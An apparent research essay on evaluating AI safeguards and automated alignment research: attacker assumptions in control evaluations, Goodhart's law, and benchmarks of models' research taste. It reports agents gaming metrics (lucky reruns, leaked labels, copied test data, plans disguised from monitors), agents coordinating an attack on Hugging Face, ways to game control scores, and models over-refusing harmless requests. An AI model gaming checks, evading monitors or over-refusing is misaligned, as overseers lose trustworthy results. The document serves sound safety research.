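The attacker's skill is probably the hardest assumption to set, because the red team may have to play a system more capable than itself. If that system exists, the red team can use it as the attacker, provided the system makes a full effort. If the developer wants to test the safeguards against next year's model, the red team has to make up for skills it lacks, perhaps with months of preparation or many more attempts than a real system would have.

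Debate researchers have the reverse problem when they weaken a judge by taking away reading time or the source text. Time and information can replace only some skill. A novice chess player with an hour for each move will still lose to a grandmaster who moves almost instantly. Measuring how much each advantage raises the red team's success rate is execution, but deciding how much extra skill the advantage stands for is judgment.

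Researchers could instead weaken the defender by having today's best model attack safeguards built around a much smaller model. This creates a large gap in ability without a superhuman attacker. As in weak-to-strong supervision, though, nobody knows whether a gap between two present-day models resembles the gap developers will eventually face.

If AI agents make up the red team, researchers again have to consider a model's motives. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the infrastructure for testing those same models, so a misaligned model could sabotage the tests. An agent that deliberately held back in its search for attacks would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Researchers who rely on its report are trusting that it sincerely tried to find attacks, which is the judgment that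 the worst-case assumption was meant to avoid.

The attacker's knowledge is easier to decide, because researchers can follow Kerckhoffs and assume that the attacker knows how the safeguards work. The setting may still justify some limits. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a social media site that might ban someone after one attempt to upload a prohibited image. An attacker could then learn little about the site's filter by trial and error, so assuming unlimited tries would be unrealistic.

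The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter more than the success rate of a single attempt. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the safeguards catch it otherwise. If the developer permanently shuts the system down after catching an attack, the attacker gets one try and the risk is 2%. If the developer restarts the system instead, and it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The red team can measure the 2%, but the number of attempts depends on what the developer would do after catching an attack.

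Kerckhoffs had a similar dispute about how long a cipher needed to hold. Some authorities thought three or four hours were enough, because wartime orders soon went out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it could matter for longer. An enemy who had deciphered one message could also immediately read later ones in the same key. An AI system's first successful attack might likewise make later ones easier, a possibility that the calculation with independent attempts leaves out.

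Giving the attacker realistic opportunities can also make the test itself dangerous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation that gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access. A red team may therefore have to settle for a less realistic attacker that it can test safely.

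Control evaluations usually test one agent at a time, so they can easily overlook an attacker's allies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. An evaluation that assumed a single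 attacker would have missed this danger, even with perfect measurements of each agent's abilities.

Because of this incident, a blue team has to demonstrate that an agent is isolated before a red team can assume it has no allies. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents will cooperate, or how well.

### Too strong or too weak

If researchers assume too strong an attacker, they may reject useful safeguards. For example, companies expect a motivated attacker to fool statistical malware detectors, but they still use them because the detectors catch known malware from less sophisticated attackers. Gilmer and colleagues also want the attacker to have meaningful restrictions. If an attacker can beat every possible safeguard, all safeguards get the same score and the evaluation doesn't help anyone choose between them.

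Whether extra protection is worth having depends partly on how often the attacker appears. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which a hardened model is worth using over an undefended one only if the assumed attacker is present at least 7.1% of the time. The general rule is

break-even chance of attack = C / (C + B)

where C is what the safeguard costs when there is no attack and B is what it gains when there is one. A model that gave up 1 point of accuracy on ordinary images and gained 13 points under attack would break even at 1/14, which is also about 7.1%.

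Applying this rule to an AI system requires an estimate of the chance that the system would attack, which the worst-case assumption made unnecessary. Researchers can do without a precise estimate if the safeguard imposes little burden or the possible harm is very large. If B is 1,000 times C, the safeguard is worth using once the chance of attack exceeds 0.1%, and researchers would need very good evidence about the system's motives to show that the chance is lower than that. If B is only 5 times C, the break-even chance is about 17%, and researchers with different views of the system's motives will reach different decisions. The worst-case assumption is therefore easier to defend for catastrophic harms than for minor ones. The IAEA similarly suggests a design basis threat where the consequences could be severe and allows a less rigorous description of the threat for many lower-consequence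 cases.

Assuming too weak an attacker makes a defense look safer than it is. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 published defenses for machine learning models were less robust than their developers had reported. An incomplete search for attacks can inflate a defense's score, as it can in control evaluations. Gilmer and colleagues describe a way to check for this by comparing two attackers, one of which knows more than the other. The one that knows more can do everything the other can, so if it succeeds less often, the red team hasn't finished searching. An AI agent could run this check on many pairs of attackers, but it would find only weaknesses in the search, not attributes that the researchers had left out of both attackers.

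A developer will probably notice sooner if the assumed attacker is too strong than if it is too weak. Employees see useful work blocked every day when the assumption is too strong, but nothing looks wrong with a weak assumption until an attack succeeds. Developers may therefore face steady pressure to relax the assumption, which is a good reason to have someone else set it.

Testing safeguards against several attackers would show how much the results depend on which attacker is assumed. One might know nothing about the safeguards, another might know everything except which outputs a person will check, and a third might know as much as the second but work in a group. AI agents could do much of the testing, since the rules for each attacker would be fixed. People would still have to decide which of the three a safeguard must withstand before the developer can use the system.

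AI developers would also need a plan for attackers stronger than the one they assume. In the IAEA's scheme, the state is mainly responsible for adversaries too strong for the operator and has to cover them in its contingency plans. An AI developer that tests its safeguards only against a single agent would need to decide in advance who responds if several agents attack together.

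## How automated researchers game oversight and control metrics

Control researchers assume an AI system is hostile because they can't rule it out. AI agents doing oversight research have already gamed their own scores, though no one asked them to act as attackers. In both of Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers, some agents looked for ways to raise their scores without improving supervision or making a model safer.

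### Four ways a metric can fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, usually taken to mean that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. It distinguishes the goal, G, from the metric, M, which is what people can measure.

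Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model,

M = G + noise

so a method with a very high M probably has a high G and some good luck as well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Likewise, the method with the highest performance gap recovered (PGR) in a weak-to-strong experiment is probably a good one that also had a lucky training run.

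In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a system into a region where the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Suppose an AI judge rates conversations for harm. Among models that write normal sentences, a lower harm rating usually means a safer model. But a model so damaged that it writes babble also gets a low harm rating, because the judge finds nothing harmful in the text. Chen and colleagues added a check for babble to their largest experiments for this reason. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behavior changes sharply instead of gradually.

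Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve quality by changing a feature that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. Similarly, judges in a debate experiment might do better after long critiques because careful critics write more. A rule requiring long critiques would then make critics write more without making them more careful.

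Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. An AI agent rewarded for PGR is in the same position as the breeders if it can access the hidden labels. A worse case is an agent that wants a particular outcome and knows how the researchers will choose safeguards. It could attack a weak safeguard half-heartedly so that it scores well and the researchers adopt it.

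In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law because the models it tested were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, but by 2026 agents were using some of them.

### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues had agents train a strong model using a weak model's supervision. They removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces and put the scoring on a separate server, but the agents still found several ways to score well without doing the assigned training.

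Some of these were shortcuts in the data. On the math problems, the most common answer was often the right one. For the code dataset, the researchers had collected solutions from many models so that no single model's style would bias the results. This mix created a shortcut, because some models' solutions were correct more often than others', and agents learned to group the solutions by which model had written them.

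Agents also picked random seeds that happened to give high scores. A seed is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples. An agent could train several models with the same method but different seeds, then keep the best-scoring one. In the most extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next generation of models and then repeated the process.

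Agents also learned some of the hidden labels from the scoring service, because any score computed from those labels reveals a little about them.

On the code dataset, agents wrote tests for the solutions and ran them, as a programmer would to check whether code works. This counts as gaming here only because the dataset stands in for work that nobody can check by running it, and the agents' method bypassed both the weak supervisor and the strong model.

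None of the researchers had predicted this before they ran the agents. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches. The researchers had allowed unlimited submissions, which made the gaming worse, but a limit suppressed it only when set to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, which would leave an agent almost no feedback to learn from. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and gamed the metrics in the same ways.

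The usual test for shortcuts also failed. Wen and colleagues had set aside test questions from a different or harder source, on which a method that relied on quirks of the training data should do badly. But on math and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the dataset still scored well. For code, this is probably because both sets of questions came from the same collection and differed only in difficulty, so they may have shared those patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

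### Cheating under closer watch

Chen and colleagues ran their study with more safeguards, and afterward a monitoring program checked every agent's record, including its reasoning. The program split each record into chunks and rated them for suspicion from 1 to 5. It flagged the whole record if any chunk was rated 4 or higher, which meant a clear attempt to cheat, successful or not. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged record in full.

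Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved confirmed cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, it disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the reviewer. Some methods fall into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

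A rate of 2.4% averages out to about four attempts for each of the ten alignment failures. It is probably an undercount, because the monitor works best when an agent writes down what it is doing. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they expect that an agent more intent on reward could manipulate evaluations or tamper with the scoring.

Other experiments have found much higher rates of gaming where agents had more access to the test data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to train a small model for a particular benchmark and forbade them to train on the test questions. An AI judge audited the code and found 23 violations by five agents. Some agents copied test questions into data they labeled synthetic, and one renamed functions to make copied problems look different.

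Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. The evidence is thin for the link Rank and colleagues see between capability and rule-breaking, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations.

Some of the violations may have been mistakes. One benchmark's evaluation questions were stored under the name "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them as training data. In another run, the same agent acknowledged a ban on generating data with a paid service, then broke it more than four hours later, probably because the instruction was no longer in its context. Chen and colleagues' agents were less likely to have this problem because they started a new session for each iteration and reread their briefing.

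Telling agents not to cheat has had little effect. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) consists of three simple prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raises the public score but fails on hidden data. Across seven agents, 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking. Warning agents against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 points on average, although it fell by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 8.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Asking agents to assess whether each experiment was valid as they logged it made no difference.

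The 57.1% counts any submission that does well on the public score and fails at the intended task. Prasad and colleagues include submissions produced by ordinary optimization, and half of the runs included no warning, so the figure is not a rate of deliberate dishonesty. But ignorance doesn't explain most cases. Among the runs that both AI judges had called reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time and submitted the solution anyway.

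### What each guard stops

Instructions are weak protection, so Chen and colleagues built most of their safeguards into the experiment. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden in files that only the scoring program could open. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. This prevented them from learning hidden labels in the most direct way, by choosing the answer to each question and seeing how the score changed.

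However, Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, taking the one that did best on it for the tests on larger models and in Petri, the auditing tool. They treat Petri as the real test because they did not use its results to make that choice.

The geometric mean keeps an agent from improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others, but it helps much less when all the benchmarks share a weakness. For example, a model that refuses everything scores well on most tests of harmful behavior.

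The capability check doesn't solve that problem, because none of its tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests. Chen and colleagues therefore added a separate refusal check in some experiments. When agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed this check had better safety scores than those that passed, closing 80.1% of the gap on average compared with 28.6%. On another benchmark the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

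A code monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, enforced the bans on benchmark data and on help from stronger models by reading each method's program before training. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that changed a line had to apply again. This stopped agents from getting approval for one program and running another, but they could still mislead the monitor about what a program was for, as they attempted to do with the eight disguised plans.

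The last safeguard was a short paper that an agent had to write about each method before seeing any results. The system froze the text and later published it with the score, and a second monitor checked that it matched the code. This prevented an agent from seeing which benchmark improved and then claiming that the method had been designed to improve it. But the frozen text doesn't show how many other methods the agent tried, and many attempts can inflate the best score without any cheating.

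### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose an agent tries n methods that are all equally good, and each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of σ points. On average, the best score will be too high by

σ × eₙ

where eₙ is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 150 draws, eₙ is about 2.65. If the noise is two points, the best method will look about five points better than it is.

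| Equally good methods tried | Average overstatement of the best, with noise of two points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 150 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 |

If the noise comes from the scoring, the second row also applies to an agent that submits the same model ten times. The agent gains about three points on average without improving the model. This helps explain why resubmission was the most common form of cheating that Chen and colleagues found, and the only one that succeeded.

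Real methods differ in quality, which makes the problem smaller. If true quality also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of τ, then

expected true advantage = observed advantage × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ at three points and σ at two, the best of 150 methods will appear about 9.6 points better than average but actually be about 6.6 points better. The search has found a good method, but its reported score is about three points too high. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Researchers need estimates of τ and σ to apply it, which they can get by rerunning a sample of methods.

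A simpler remedy is to retrain the winner with new seeds and score it on new questions. Reusing the old questions would remove the luck of the training run but not the luck of which questions were in the test.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that two open-source systems that write research papers automatically used test results when deciding which experiments to report. To check how much those results mattered, the researchers reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments and left the training and validation scores unchanged. The systems systematically favored experiments with strong test scores, even when the other scores were weak.

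In control evaluations, the same effect can hide most of the risk. If 150 safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and a blue team tests each one against 100 attacks, the best will typically score about 97%. The team would report that about 3% of attacks get through when the true figure is 10%.

### When an agent can choose its own opposition

An agent that works on safeguards could raise its safety score without relying on luck if it could also influence the red team. Suppose the safeguards catch 60 attacks and 20 succeed, for a safety score of 75%. If the agent adds 100 clumsy attacks and the safeguards catch all of them, the score rises to 160 out of 180, or 89%, even though the safeguards haven't improved.

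Scoring a safeguard by the worst attack against it prevents this kind of padding, since adding weak attacks can't raise a minimum. But it also gives the agent a reason to stop looking for strong attacks. In the earlier invented example of worst-case scoring, one safeguard's score fell from 88% to 48% when the red team found a fourth attack. An agent rewarded for the safety score would do better to stop searching after the third.

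The agent could similarly benefit from choosing easy tasks, such as those that give an attacker few opportunities or are so routine that anything harmful stands out. It could also raise the usefulness score by weakening the trusted model that serves as the baseline. If the safeguarded system scores 54% and the untrusted model scores 60%, lowering the trusted model's score from 30% to 20% raises usefulness from 0.80 to 0.85.

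The agent could game these metrics without intending to. If it tried many versions of an evaluation and kept the one with the highest safety score, it would tend to end up with weak red teams and easy tasks.

No study has yet measured whether agents game control metrics. Chen and colleagues suggest letting agents optimize safeguards against control benchmarks, but only as future work. The reason to expect such gaming is that agents have gamed other metrics. For example, models learned to exploit a weak judge in debate training.

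Luo and colleagues came closest to measuring this kind of gaming when they tested whether research systems choose easy tasks. They created 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, hid the levels, and asked two systems to pick four datasets for testing a new method. When the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset, one system, The AI Scientist v2, made 47.1% of its picks from the easiest level. Without those scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. The other system mostly picked the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

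The result for The AI Scientist v2 suggests that an agent may drift toward easy tasks when it can see which ones are easy. It doesn't establish why, since the system may have been looking for good scores or may have treated high previous scores as a sign of an established benchmark. Nobody was rewarding the system for a safety score, so it could behave better or worse in a control evaluation.

The sensible precaution is to give an agent that designs safeguards no say over the attacks or tasks used to test them. Researchers can reward a separate red team for successful attacks and let an impartial group choose the tasks, as Soto proposes. This removes the direct incentive to keep the red team weak, but red and blue agents that run on the same model still share its blind spots.

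### Warning signs and checks

A large gap between public and hidden scores is the clearest warning sign in the published data. In Prasad and colleagues' classification task, the median drop in accuracy on hidden data was 25 points for runs that AI judges labeled as reward hacking and half a point for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Most of the other runs also did slightly worse on hidden data, so a small drop is normal and only a large one needs explaining.

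Flaws in automated research are much harder to detect from the finished paper alone than with the logs and code. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for four kinds of flaw. Given only the paper, it answered a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was correct 74% of the time. Some of the papers omitted that the research system had tested its method on a small part of the data, or on data it had made up.

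Most of the checks in this table come from the experiments above. Scrambling the labels is an additional suggestion.

| Warning sign | What may have happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls sharply on hidden data | The method relies on a shortcut in the dataset | Test it on a new dataset that someone built in a different way |
| The best method does worse when rerun | The agent picked a lucky seed | Retrain with several new seeds, use new questions and report the number of attempts |
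| The agent sends many nearly identical submissions | It is waiting for a lucky score or learning the hidden labels | Log every submission and accept trained models instead of predictions |
| The code uses tools or data that the description leaves out | The method bypasses the weak supervisor and the strong model | Scramble the weak labels and substitute a much weaker student, which should make the score collapse |
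| Refusals rise along with the safety score | The model looks safer because it helps less | Measure refusals on harmless requests |
| The safeguards easily catch every attack | The red team is feeble | Plant a weakness, see whether the team finds it, and bring in a second team |
| The agent chose tasks with high previous scores | The tasks are easy | Hide the previous scores or draw tasks at random from someone else's list |
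| The logs contain runs or data choices that the paper omits | The agent reported selectively | Audit the logs and code along with the paper |

A check becomes less reliable once agents can optimize against it. In Chen and colleagues' week-long experiments on larger models, the highest-scoring GLM-4-32B model that passed the refusal check was exactly at the limit, and its 72-billion-parameter counterpart passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. With margins this small, either model might fail if the check were repeated. Researchers therefore need at least one check whose results the agents never receive, and they should run it only after choosing the method to report.

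## How well AI systems make research judgments

In most of the experiments so far, people chose the task, the metric and the rules, and AI agents worked within them. To make those choices themselves, agents would need research taste, the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it.

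Tests published in 2026 suggest that the best models now have at least as much tactical taste as experts when they have a score to improve. But most of them do no better than guessing when picking the better of two AI safety proposals.

### Picking the better safety proposal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. The study started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship program. These covered AI control, scalable oversight and models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted the proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions.

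Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the 135 new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues compare the two pairs' scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better. Afterward they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. The benchmark therefore keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the first on 77% of these pairs.

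The 92 pairs are therefore the comparisons that researchers found clearest. The recorded discussions show why most comparisons are hard. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers made different predictions about the results, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. More careful reading wouldn't settle these disagreements, because they are about judgment. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal.

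The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of taste by itself. Its improvement with more reasoning effort is better evidence. Its score rose from 48% to 60% in the original version of the test, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions.

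Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If both figures come from the same setup, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. On those 18, models tended to favor whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, which is encouraging but amounts to about three pairs.

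Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. TASTE scores don't seem to improve automatically as models get better at other work.

One commenter objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web. Another commenter pointed out that only the researchers had discussed their answers. One of the benchmark's developers conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their answers.

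These objections weaken the comparison with people more than the finding about models. Hurried scores are noisy, but other researchers could still predict them 77% of the time, and the models mostly could not. I'm less sure that the scores measure quality, because all ten researchers came from two organizations in the same research community, and some of their agreement may reflect a shared outlook.

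### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models a fixed problem and measures how efficiently they experiment. The tested model describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the result, so the tested model's coding skill doesn't count. The tested model then designs the next experiment, continuing until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data, modeling human preferences and aligning a model against adversarial prompts.

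Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the literature and then worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

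where both figures are for reaching the same score. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's multipliers often differ greatly between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, in which the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

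Models have recently become much quicker at reaching a good solution, but there is no sign of a similar acceleration in the quality of their best solution after the full 40 hours. That quality has improved at a steady rate, doubling relative to the experts every 14.6 months.

Models succeeded mostly by combining and adjusting known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts invented nothing by this standard either, so the tasks may not have required it. Unlike the models, the best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, which makes it easier to mistake a lucky run for a better method.

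According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in a real research session with the one the human researcher took. Opus 4.7's step was better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%.

### Why a model can do well on one test and badly on the other

A model can recover from a bad choice in TasteVal but not in TASTE. In TasteVal, it gets a score after each experiment and can drop an idea that failed, so mediocre first guesses waste little more than some GPU time. In TASTE, it gives one answer without seeing any results. TasteVal also measures success by a score on hidden data, whereas TASTE compares the model's answer with a person's opinion of work that nobody has done.

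Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by withholding it on four tasks. The models knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically reliable. The experts never tried these versions, so the lower figures compare a model without a score to an expert who had one. Still, a loss of about half is plausible and would leave a strong model with considerable skill.

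Models also struggled to rank ordinary machine learning experiments, so although safety research may be harder to judge, that can't be the whole explanation. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models recent papers on language processing and had them propose five small experiments at a time. The models forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

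By the auditors' judgments and the novelty checks, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new. The models' forecasts were also better than assuming the average success rate. But their rankings added little, because a model's first choice was the auditors' favorite in 38% of cases and the experiment it had written down first did about as well. A random pick would have matched in 20% of cases. The six models included Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, all of which Jaffe and Sherburn also tested. Nearly the same systems can therefore work efficiently toward a score without reliably identifying which of their own ideas matters most.

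Every experiment in Kanke's study would run regardless of its ranking, and the models had this information when ranking the experiments. The models might have reasoned more carefully if they had been spending a limited budget. The study also has no human baseline, and people may rank experiments poorly too. Kanke cites earlier work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but this advantage disappeared after researchers carried out the ideas. Even an expert's opinion of a proposal can therefore be a poor guide to how the work turns out.

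### Predicting the rest of a safety paper

An August 2026 study compared models' proposals with published research instead of opinions. The researchers took four recent safety papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to predict the follow-up experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal was essentially the same as a hidden experiment, ignoring any difference in the predicted result.

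For one paper, the models together found all 8 hidden experiments, and for another they found only 2 of 7. The results varied more between papers than between models. On all four papers, Sonnet 4.6 found more experiments on average than the newer Fable 5.

The hardest paper was about models that seem well behaved until a prompt contains a cue related to their harmful training data. Five of its hidden experiments involved inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad behavior while asking for that behavior, so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. No model connected this technique to the paper's topic. When the researchers revealed one of the five experiments, models sometimes proposed a close variant, but none found the two least obvious ones in 35 attempts.

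A model's ideas can be good even if they don't match the paper's. One model suggested giving the finished model to a red team that knew nothing about its training, to see whether the team could find the cue. That seems like a good experiment. A commenter building a similar test noted that some papers could have gone in many justifiable directions, and preferred to test only for experiments needed to support the main claim, such as an essential control.

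The same commenter found an error in the study's check for memorized papers, which had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorized a paper from that December. A second check found no sign that any model had memorized that paper, and both sides agreed that memorization probably hadn't affected the results. The commenter was more worried about the small number of papers and attempts, and about whether the models had performed as well as they could.

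The result also provides little evidence of how well the model selects experiments. A model that finds six of eight experiments among 64 proposals has shown breadth, but a researcher with the budget for eight experiments would still need to know which eight to run.

### Spotting an unsound plan

Agents could waste less of that budget if they could at least reject experiments that can't answer the question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,099 research plans extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Ho and colleagues removed the results and asked 12 models whether each plan was a sound way to test its hypothesis. They compared the models' answers with the conference reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out papers with middling scores or too much disagreement between reviewers.

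| Average of 12 models | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

The strict prompt told models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. With it, models approved far fewer plans but were on average no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The effect varied by model. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 66% of the sound plans and 28% of the unsound ones, which would make it a somewhat useful filter. GPT-5.4 was the most balanced model with the ordinary prompt but rejected every plan with the strict one.

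The reviewers had read complete papers, so a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of the method. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing any results. With the ordinary prompt, models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each plan, and given the low agreement in TASTE, a second might often have disagreed. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

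Models did notice blatant errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiment into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Mistakes in oversight experiments are usually subtler, such as withholding information from a judge when the experiment calls for a less capable one.

### Whether many attempts can replace taste

Wen and colleagues, whose agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, question whether agents need taste at all. If taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, they argue, a sufficiently diverse set of attempts might achieve the same result. For instance, estimating how likely each weak label is to be correct sounds elegant but may work less well than training a model on its own predictions, and an agent that can try both doesn't need to know in advance which is better.

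Repeated attempts raise an agent's chance of finding an idea that works, just as they raise an attacker's chance of success. An agent whose independent ideas each work 2% of the time needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, while a researcher with better taste, whose ideas work 20% of the time, needs 14. Better taste cuts computing time about tenfold in this example, but an agent that can test an idea in half an hour can manage without it. This may partly explain why ideas from experienced researchers did not measurably improve Chen and colleagues' automated search.

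The attempts have to differ, but agents often converge on the same ones. For one paper in Kanke's study, each of the four larger models ran once alone and once as a team, and all eight runs began with the same experiment. Wen and colleagues had to assign their agents different research directions to stop them from converging.

The calculation also assumes that a reliable score will pick out the ideas that worked. Suppose 3 of 150 proposals are good and nobody can run them, so a model has to choose from the descriptions. With the average error rates that Ho and colleagues found for the ordinary prompt, it would approve nearly all of the good proposals along with about 109 bad ones. Good proposals would make up 2.5% of those approved, compared with 2% of the original 150. With the strict prompt they would make up 3.6%, but the model would reject about two of the three good proposals. More attempts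 would lengthen the list without raising the share of good proposals.

Making many attempts is also a poor substitute for research taste when each attempt is slow, expensive or dangerous. Even unlimited safe attempts wouldn't be enough to choose the best proxy task, because no score measures how well each task predicts the way people will supervise a superhuman system.

### Choosing a proxy task or an attacker

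None of these tests measures how well a model chooses a proxy task for oversight or an attacker for a control evaluation.

| Test | What the model decides | What counts as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Which of two safety proposals is better | A confident researcher's preference | 60% for the best model, 77% estimated for researchers |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiment to run next | A score on hidden data | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
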